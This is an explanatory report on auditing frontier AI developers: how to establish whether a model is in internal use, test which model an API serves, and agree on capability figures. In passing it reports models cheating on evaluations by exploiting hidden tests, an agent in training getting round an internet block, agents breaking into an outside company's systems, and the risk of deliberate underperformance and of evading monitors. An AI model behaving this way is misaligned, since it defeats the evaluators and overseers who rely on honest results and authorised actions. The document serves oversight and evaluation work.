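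The launch announcement also contains indirect evidence of earlier outside access. It quotes the head of applied research at Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, on how the model performed in the company's early tests, so Harvey must have had access before 3 September. The launch continued on 29 September, when OpenAI updated the system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

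GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the bar for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. The press accounts describe tests but do not establish whether staff also used the model for real work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI is still refining the underlying model, which could shape later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it never launched GPT-6.1 Astra even if it later sells a close descendant under another name.

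The table gives the position at the end of September 2026.

| If "launched" means that | Mythos Preview | Long-horizon model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use it for real work | Yes, from 24 February | Yes, with a pause; no dates | Yes, from before 3 September | Unknown |
| Some outsiders have access | Yes, by March | No known case | Yes, from before 3 September | No known case |
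| The company has acknowledged it | Yes, in late March, after the leak | Its existence around May, its internal use on 20 July | Yes, in August | Yes, in September, when cancelling the release |
| Any paying customer can use it | No | No | Yes, after a staged rollout from 3 September | No |

On 1 March, Anthropic could have truthfully told a customer that Mythos Preview had not launched. If a regulator had asked whether staff were using it, Anthropic would have had to say yes.

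### How an auditor would establish launch status

Charnock and colleagues point out that developers have no standard procedure for reporting on internal models. They recommend disclosing how internal models relate to public ones, who has access to them, what tasks they do and what share of internal inference (running models, as opposed to training them) they account for. The procedure below turns those items into audit steps. The order of the steps, the matching of records against each other and most of the warnings are a synthesis, not an established method.

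Northfield, the invented developer, claimed on its blog that its best model was not yet in use. Its auditor first needs a claim precise enough to check, such as "on 1 October, nobody used any checkpoint of the model N7 except to test it".

The auditor then asks for an inventory of models and checkpoints, with the date of each, the model it came from and the location of every copy. Each entry should include a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but the same model saved in another numerical format will have a different hash. A list organised by product name can hide multiple versions of a model. Anthropic had successive snapshots of Mythos Preview and a version without safeguards, and engineers using any of these would have been using Mythos Preview. The inventory also covers only what the company discloses.

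Approval records show when somebody permitted a model's use. Anthropic's 24-hour review and OpenAI's evaluation before internal use should both leave dated documents. But people may start using a model long after its approval, or before it. If Northfield approved N7 for staff on 12 October but an engineer outside the testing team used it on 28 September, the approval date puts the start of internal use too late. An older model may have no separate approval, since Anthropic had no such review before Mythos Preview.

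Access lists show who could use the model, but far fewer people may have used it. An Enterprise customer whose administrator never turned Astra on would have permission to use it but no users. A list can also understate use. If Northfield's internal coding assistant has one entry, that entry could represent every engineer who uses the assistant. The auditor has to find out who or what uses each account.

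Serving logs record which checkpoint answered which request, when and for whom. They are the most direct proof that a model is in use, but tests can look like real work in them. During its review, Anthropic replayed a week of real coding requests from its staff through Mythos Preview, and OpenAI ran a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with Astra. The auditor can tell tests from real use by tracing where the output went. N7 was being tested if its code went to a scoring program, and was in real use if the code ended up in Northfield's products or in the training data for the next model.

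Labels in the logs can mislead too. Requests may go to "latest", which could mean one checkpoint in September and another in October, so the auditor needs a record of which checkpoint the label referred to on each date. Someone could also have deleted entries or sent requests through a system that keeps no log.

Computing records help an auditor check whether the logs are complete. Suppose the logs show that N7 produced 40 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in a month. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, that would take about 5,600 chip-hours. If Northfield had reserved 9,000 chip-hours for N7, the auditor would have to account for the other 3,400. The gap could come from idle time, slow requests or unlogged use, so it would be a reason to ask questions but wouldn't prove unlogged use. Verification between governments might require accounting for a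 whole data centre, which is a much bigger task.

Interviews can reveal things the auditor did not know to look for, such as a nickname for a model or a tool that bypasses the usual system. There is some precedent, since Anthropic answered written and verbal questions from METR about the risks of its models, according to Charnock and colleagues. The auditor should interview engineers and managers separately. Staff may not know which checkpoint is behind a tool, and managers can be honestly mistaken. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face, and OpenAI found out only a week later, according to Fortune.

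Finally, the auditor compares the internal account with public evidence. The GitHub submission, the Mythos leak and Harvey's comments each show that a model existed, or that somebody had access to it, by a certain date. A lack of such evidence shows very little, because most internal use leaves no public trace.

The most useful findings come from mismatches, which give the auditor something specific to pursue. Examples are a chip allocation without logs, a log without an approval, or an engineer mentioning a model that is missing from the inventory. The final report can be much shorter than the evidence. Apollo Research argues the same for reviews of how developers train their models, in which a third party examines sensitive material and reports only its conclusion. For Northfield, the published conclusion might be one line for each stage of use, with a date and a note of what the auditor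 could not check.

### Testing which model a public API serves

Outsiders can test one part of launch status, namely whether a provider is running the model it names. Customers' software sends requests to a model through an interface called an API, and customers see only the model's name and its answers. The provider might be running a compressed or modified version, or a different model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison between two sets of answers. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a reference copy of the declared model. Because models choose their words partly at random, even identical models give varying answers, so the tester compares the overall patterns. One measure of the difference is

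D² = (average similarity within the API's answers) + (average similarity within the reference answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

If both sets come from the same model, an API answer is about as similar to a reference answer as to another API answer, and D² is close to zero. The tester works out how large D² would get by chance and raises an alarm if the measured value is larger than, say, 95% of those chance values, which sets the false alarm rate at 5%.

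Gao and colleagues detected changes to a model with a median power of 77.4%, using a simple measure of similarity between texts and an average of 10 samples per prompt. Their test would therefore miss a typical change among those they tried a little more than one time in five. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints (individual API services) for four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had published. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, 31 faithful endpoints would produce one or two alarms on average, so chance is a poor explanation for 11. But the result doesn't show that the providers were dishonest, since compressing a model to save money also changes its answers.

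A provider that wants to evade the test can substitute another model for only some requests. If it does this for a tenth of them, D² falls to about a hundredth of its former value, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many samples to detect the substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) finds that tests based only on text have serious limits against this kind of evasion. The model's token probabilities provide stronger evidence, but many APIs do not reveal them. The paper also discusses secure hardware that could produce signed evidence of which model ran.

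These tests are harder to apply to Anthropic and OpenAI because neither publishes the weights of its leading models, so an auditor would need to run the reference copy inside the company. Harmless differences could also cause false positives. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode differs slightly from the version in its API, and that instructions and tools can make ChatGPT's answers differ from those in its own evaluations. The auditor would have to match those settings before drawing conclusions.

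Even a successful test would show only that customers who pay for GPT-6 Astra receive it, not whether OpenAI's staff are using a stronger model.

### Why it is hard to show that nothing else is running

One reliable log entry can prove that a model is in use, but no single record can rule out the use of an undeclared model, because the auditor would have to know that the search covered every machine, account and checkpoint.

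Random checks can detect widespread use of undeclared models, but they are likely to miss isolated use. Suppose Northfield ran 10,000 computing jobs in October, and its auditor checks 300 at random and finds only declared models. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs had used undeclared models, the auditor would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one job had, the chance would have been 3%. Both figures assume that the list of jobs was complete, which is itself in doubt.

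OpenAI's disclosures in September 2026 show how an outside list can miss unreleased models. On 20 September, an agent in training got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports OpenAI's statement that the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI therefore had at least two unreleased models that month. The public learned about one through this incident and about the other because OpenAI cancelled its release. OpenAI might not have mentioned a third model that caused no trouble and had no release date.

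An auditor cannot realistically prove that nothing is hidden, but can state how large a hidden use the audit would probably have caught. Northfield's auditor could report that it found no undeclared model and would probably have detected one that took up more than 1% of the jobs on the company's own machines. It should add that it did not examine rented machines. A company officer could sign an attestation covering what the auditor could not search.

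### How quickly an answer goes out of date

An audit of Anthropic that ended on 23 February could have correctly found that Mythos Preview was not in general internal use, but that would no longer have been true the next day. An auditor who visited OpenAI while it had paused the long-horizon model could have correctly reported that no staff had access to it. Without the earlier logs, the auditor might have missed that staff had been using it shortly before. Every finding therefore needs to state the period it covers as well as its date.

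Work on a model's successors can begin before the model is released. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, six days before it released Astra.

UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) proposes testing models periodically throughout their life, for example when one exceeds the previous best during training or when a developer adds significant new tools. Auditors could sensibly recheck launch status at the same points, although the institute's proposal concerns capability and risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores for internal models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Checking launch status only on a fixed timetable would not be enough, because the 42 days between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its announcement could fall entirely between two quarterly checks. An auditor could then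 miss the whole period when only the company and a few outsiders knew what the model could do.

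## Agreeing on a capability figure: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Finding out what a model can do is harder than finding out who used it, because the result depends on the test as well as the model. In 2026, this effect was large for two OpenAI models. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted runs where the model cheated. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% with another.

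### How METR fits a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express what AI systems can do in terms of human work. Its current suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each answer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish a task in 2 hours and 8 hours, its length is 4 hours, the square root of 2 × 8.

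The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In a simple form, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With h = 10 hours and b = 1.5, the model would have a 74% chance on a 5-hour task and a 26% chance on a 20-hour one. Its 80% time horizon would be 4 hours.

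A ten-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed about half the time across tasks that take human experts ten hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for ten hours, and success rates vary between tasks of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR probably also overestimates how long tasks take, because its paid experts know less about each task than someone who does that kind of work every day.

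To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on its horizon. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would take. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

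### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task did not allow. On one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with ReAct, its usual simple harness.

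METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, but it also calculated results with those runs discarded and with them counted as successes. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks once each, succeeds honestly on 9, cheats on 4 and fails 7. Its success rate is 9/20, or 45%, if cheating counts as failure, 9/16, or 56%, if the tester discards the cheating runs, and 13/20, or 65%, if cheating counts as success.

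These percentages are much closer together than METR's three estimates because a time horizon also depends on which tasks the model cheated on. Suppose ten of the 20 tasks take a person 1 hour and the other ten take 16 hours. The model succeeds honestly on 7 of the short tasks and fails 3. On the long tasks, it succeeds honestly on 2, cheats on 4 and fails 4. Fitting the curve to these results gives the horizons in the third column.

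| Cheating runs | Success rate in the example | Time horizon in the example | METR's estimate for Sol | 95% interval for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 45% | 2.9 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 56% | 4.6 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 65% | About 200 hours | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If cheating counts as success, the invented model passes 70% of the short tasks and 60% of the long ones. The fitted curve falls so little between them that it reaches 50% only at a task length far beyond the longest in the test. Something similar probably happened with Sol, since METR found that discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks.

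Counting cheating as failure makes sense because whoever assigned the work would not have got what they asked for. But it can understate a model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding the runs avoids guessing what the model could have done, but the remaining tasks are then unlikely to be a fair sample. Counting cheating as success credits skill at finding exploits, which a security agency would want to know about. However, the human times no longer apply, because a task that takes an expert 16 hours of honest work may take far less time to cheat on. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure is therefore the best of the three for a time horizon, provided that readers treat the result as a cautious figure.

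METR did not consider any of its three numbers a robust measurement, but it concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that Sol met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. This judgement is plausible, but METR based it on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so it depends partly on the developer's own figures.

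### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of turn-based games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline, so it can lose marks for solving a game inefficiently.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had objected to the test's official harness. Sol had scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed two features of the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations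 (which OpenAI calls compaction). Sol's score on them rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize tested Astra in both ways, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for preserving reasoning between requests and compacting long conversations. These are some of the results on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

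| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Reasoning effort still mattered a great deal in the Standard harness, although "low" scored worse than "none". A tester who reported only one setting could have given a score as low as 17.5% or as high as 62.7%.

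OpenAI and ARC Prize agreed on the scores but used them differently. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that Astra had saturated the test with 99.9%. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies and the adapter as a measure of what a model can do with its provider's own tools. It believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and said it was not claiming that Astra was one, though it called Astra a major advance. It decided to publish both kinds of score with clear labels.

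Many reports left out those labels and compared Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage did this. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

The adapter score is more informative for an auditor who wants to know programme capability, because OpenAI's staff can use the same features. But it requires more trust in the company, because ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that OpenAI's system keeps between requests and so cannot check everything that contributed to the score.

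### When the test is wrong

Both parties can follow the same rules and still get a wrong figure if the test contains errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and its answer also takes a lot of work to check. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

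The final count was higher. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Tier 4, the hardest section, shrank from 50 problems to 43, and Epoch AI corrected 12 of those.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the corrections, but the order of the models stayed broadly similar. This makes sense, because a wrong answer key affects every model that solves the problem correctly. Test errors therefore distort comparisons between models less than claims about how much of the subject one model has mastered. An agreed figure also needs to include the test version, since scores from May and July are not comparable.

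### Other reasons for disagreement

The auditor and the developer may have tested different checkpoints. For Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently with fewer safeguards, which might score higher on tasks that the final checkpoint refuses. METR's chart of time horizons includes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and that version's result may not hold for the version customers received.

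The two sides may also have put different amounts of work into elicitation. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks. Anthropic's staff could work with the model for longer and knew more about it. Measured capability also depends on the budget. FrontierMath allows a model a million tokens per problem, and a company could allow far more for important work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's proposed "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300 on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that rewards faster training.

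Leakage may also raise a score, because a model that has seen the problems or answers in training can do well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Epoch AI and METR keep most or all of their tasks private for this reason. But OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Although this does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, a competitor would have grounds to ask for a score on the rest.

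A test also stops distinguishing between models once they score near its maximum. OpenAI reported 98% for Astra on FrontierMath's Tier 4, which has so few problems that each is worth more than two points. Astra had therefore missed about one, and a much stronger model could hardly have scored higher. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus argues that METR's suite has plenty of room left if testers require models to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. This is a fair point about reliability, and METR does publish an 80% horizon. But METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that faulty tasks would affect the result more.

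METR has since added longer tasks. It published newer estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Hamza Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. "About a working week" is too vague to serve as an agreed figure. The results were much weaker on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

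Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately underperform. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR judged it unlikely that GPT-5 had deliberately underperformed, partly because another AI system had reviewed GPT-5's reasoning for signs of this. Written answers from OpenAI also made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. With Sol, METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment.

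The value of a clean review depends on its detection rate, which is how often the method would catch a model that was holding back. Suppose an auditor thinks before the review that there is a 10% chance a model is holding back, and that the review never raises a false alarm. If the method catches 80% of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If it catches 30%, the chance is still about 7%. METR's judgement about GPT-5 was qualitative and did not include a detection rate. METR adds that models might learn to hide bad behaviour as developers train against it, and that an ordinary pre-release test cannot rule this out because doing so requires deep access to the company's systems.

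### A procedure for reaching an agreed figure

An auditor and a developer can remove many of these differences before they run any tests. The following procedure combines existing practices at METR and ARC Prize with remedies for the problems above.

1. The two sides identify the checkpoint by its hash and write down its safeguards, the harness, the tools, the reasoning setting, the token budget and the number of runs. If they cannot agree on a harness, they use two and label the results.
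2. They fix the scoring rules before seeing any results. The rules define cheating, name the people who will decide doubtful cases, and specify what happens to a faulty task.
3. The auditor keeps the main tasks secret and provides a small practice set on which both sides can improve their elicitation.
4. Each side runs the main test separately. They then compare full transcripts for the tasks on which their results differ.
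5. They publish a range and the reason for any gap that remains.

METR uses a practice set to choose the harness and a larger, separate set for the measurement. It looks for cheating with automatic searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. The fourth step would add time and let the developer see the tasks during its own run. The auditor would have to retire those tasks or keep the developer's run on machines the auditor controls.

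Both sides should also decide in advance how large a gap needs explaining. Suppose each tests the same model once on its own random sample of 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 60%. Chance alone will put their results more than 10 percentage points apart about one time in eight. Using the same tasks removes some of this variation, because neither side can draw an easier sample than the other.

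The procedure would have been of limited help with Sol. METR had already fixed its scoring rule but still did not trust the headline figure of 11.3 hours it produced. A second run by OpenAI could have been affected by the same flaws in the tasks. Closing the exploits, clarifying the instructions and testing the model again would have been more useful, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The second step should therefore include a repeat test if cheating exceeds an agreed level. If Sol then found new exploits, the parties could publish the range of 5 to 40 hours with a warning that the upper end was unreliable.

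It would have worked much better for Astra. The parties would have recognised that they disagreed about the harness, run the test with both harnesses, and published 62.7% and 99.9% with the reason for the difference. ARC Prize did almost exactly this. Since 99.9% is at the test's ceiling, the published conclusion should also say that Astra's ability on such games could be higher than the test can measure.

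A developer that is launching a product wants a high score and has good reason to show testers its best harness. If a high score would trigger a legal duty or delay a release, the same developer might put less effort into elicitation, which would make a second run by the developer a weak check. An attestation could help, such as a signed statement that nobody in the company had obtained a materially higher result with the same checkpoint.

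The auditor also needs the right to publish. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and that both sides understood it to be about confidential information. But METR acknowledges OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. An agreement on testing should let the auditor publish at least the range, the conditions and the fact that a disagreement remains.

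Even an agreed figure can soon describe an old model. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

### Is a threshold or a ranking easier to agree on?

A threshold is easier to apply when the model is clearly on one side of it. Suppose a rule covered any model with a time horizon above 4 hours. All three estimates for Sol are above 4 hours, as are the lower ends of both intervals that METR published, so the parties would not need to agree on how to score cheating. If the threshold were 100 hours, whether the rule covered Sol would depend almost entirely on the scoring method. In 2025, METR estimated a wide range of 75 to 350 minutes for the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, and still found that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement.

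Thresholds that describe real-world effects are harder to apply than one set in hours. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at close to twice their earlier rate, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Someone who put the rate at 1.3 times, or who had a different view of what counts as dramatic, could reasonably disagree.

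A time horizon alone cannot settle that kind of question. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real task that models complete 80% of the time. His estimate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments of his own, and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons he projects from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of this gap may come from METR's task lengths, because an expert who knows the work can finish much faster than METR's testers. But the gap is too large for a regulator to assume that a model with a 20-hour horizon can take over 20-hour projects inside a company.

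Rankings can stay the same despite errors that affect all models alike, as FrontierMath's did, but they are only reliable if every model is measured under the same conditions. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be ahead of both. Rankings also vary by field, so two companies can each truthfully claim to be ahead. In Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

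A ranking also doesn't show how large a lead is or whether the leading model is dangerous. It may be enough for a customer choosing between products, but for a regulator a threshold finding is usually better, as long as the auditor publishes the range behind it. The rule should specify in advance how to classify a model whose range crosses the threshold. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, it makes sense to treat such a model as above the threshold until the developer provides better evidence.

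## Public declarations of internal progress by Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made several public declarations about their internal progress. Anthropic estimated how much of its AI research Claude was leading. OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyberattack capability, released mathematics written by an unreleased model, and published a series showing how well its models predict text. In each case, the company measured itself. Outsiders can check some of these declarations much more thoroughly than others.

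### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic published some of that evidence in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its main figure was the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", which it put at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

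"Leads" is AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and AL4 as AI completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above and none at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3.

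To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic arranged the tasks into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of which were the most specific types of task. Claude then researched how staff carried out each type of work and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

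According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. The risk is greatest at the line between AL3 and AL4, because so much of the work lies just below it. If the grader had wrongly rated a tenth of the tasks that belonged at AL3 as AL4, the true share of work led by Claude would be about 19% instead of 26%.

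Nobody outside Anthropic can check the figure without the records. An auditor who had them could check it with fairly little effort by having people who had not seen Claude's ratings rate 200 randomly chosen tasks, which would give the share to within about six percentage points. A result of 10% would show that the declaration was wrong. The auditor should also ask how Anthropic rated February's work, since the task list came from July and might leave out work that staff had stopped doing by then. Because the figure covers Claude as a whole, the auditor would need a breakdown by checkpoint to learn how much of the work an unreleased model was doing.

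Even an accurate percentage may not show how much faster research is going. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. If Claude runs thousands of small experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before, its share of the work rises even though people do as much as they did before.

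Anthropic's earlier figure, a fourfold average gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview, had a similar problem. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, with a guess that speeding up each person's work fivefold would be enough to double progress. If so, either AI progress had already sped up considerably or "productivity" meant something weaker than working four times as fast. Outsiders could raise this objection without inside access because Anthropic had published both the gain and how it interpreted it.

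The September declaration also covered monitoring and computing power. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. These numbers measure the workload but not the detection rate, since a monitor that missed most dangerous actions would also block very few.

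Anthropic estimates that safety work received about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, and it calls this estimate conservative. An auditor would want to choose the week, because a company that chooses its own could pick one when safety work received an unusually large share.

### OpenAI's research intern and the Critical level

OpenAI declared on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its "automated research intern" milestone. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence was OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks still needed human intervention.

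The definition allows this, since an intern works under direction, but it also makes the claim hard to refute. A checker would first have to settle who picks the tasks, how often the system must succeed, and how much a person can help before the work counts as the person's own. A low success rate on new tasks would then show that the declaration was false.

Outsiders can make a rough comparison by testing released models on real work. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work and reported in *Our latest work* that none met its standard for an employee. This is some reason for caution about the word "intern", but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, which concerns well-defined tasks and may rest on better internal tools.

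On 1 September, OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first model dangerous enough to be designated Critical. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework reserved that level for, among other things, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Customers cannot test whether Astra can do this, because the released version refuses advanced security tasks. Testers with an unrestricted version can, but if they fail to produce such attacks, OpenAI can reply that they did not elicit the model's full ability. A claim that a model is below the Critical level would be easier to refute, because a series of successful attacks would disprove it.

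### Mathematics from an unreleased model

A mathematical result is much easier to check, because the reader needs only the proof. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not launched (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

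If a model really wrote a valid proof of a new theorem, its developer's programme is at least that capable. The proof doesn't show how many problems the model failed to solve, how much computing power it used or whether a mathematician steered it. Solving 722 of 1,000 problems would suggest a far more dependable system than solving 722 of 100,000, and an auditor could get the number attempted from the logs. The manuscripts also show that the model was running by October, but not when staff first used it.

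### The perplexity series

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed a measure that companies normally keep secret. It applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into products.

A base model gives a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

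L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

L is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is e^L. Lower values of both are better. If a model assigned probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to the correct tokens in three places, the negative logarithms would be 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and L, their average, would be 0.80. The perplexity would be about 2.2, equivalent to an even choice between 2.2 tokens.

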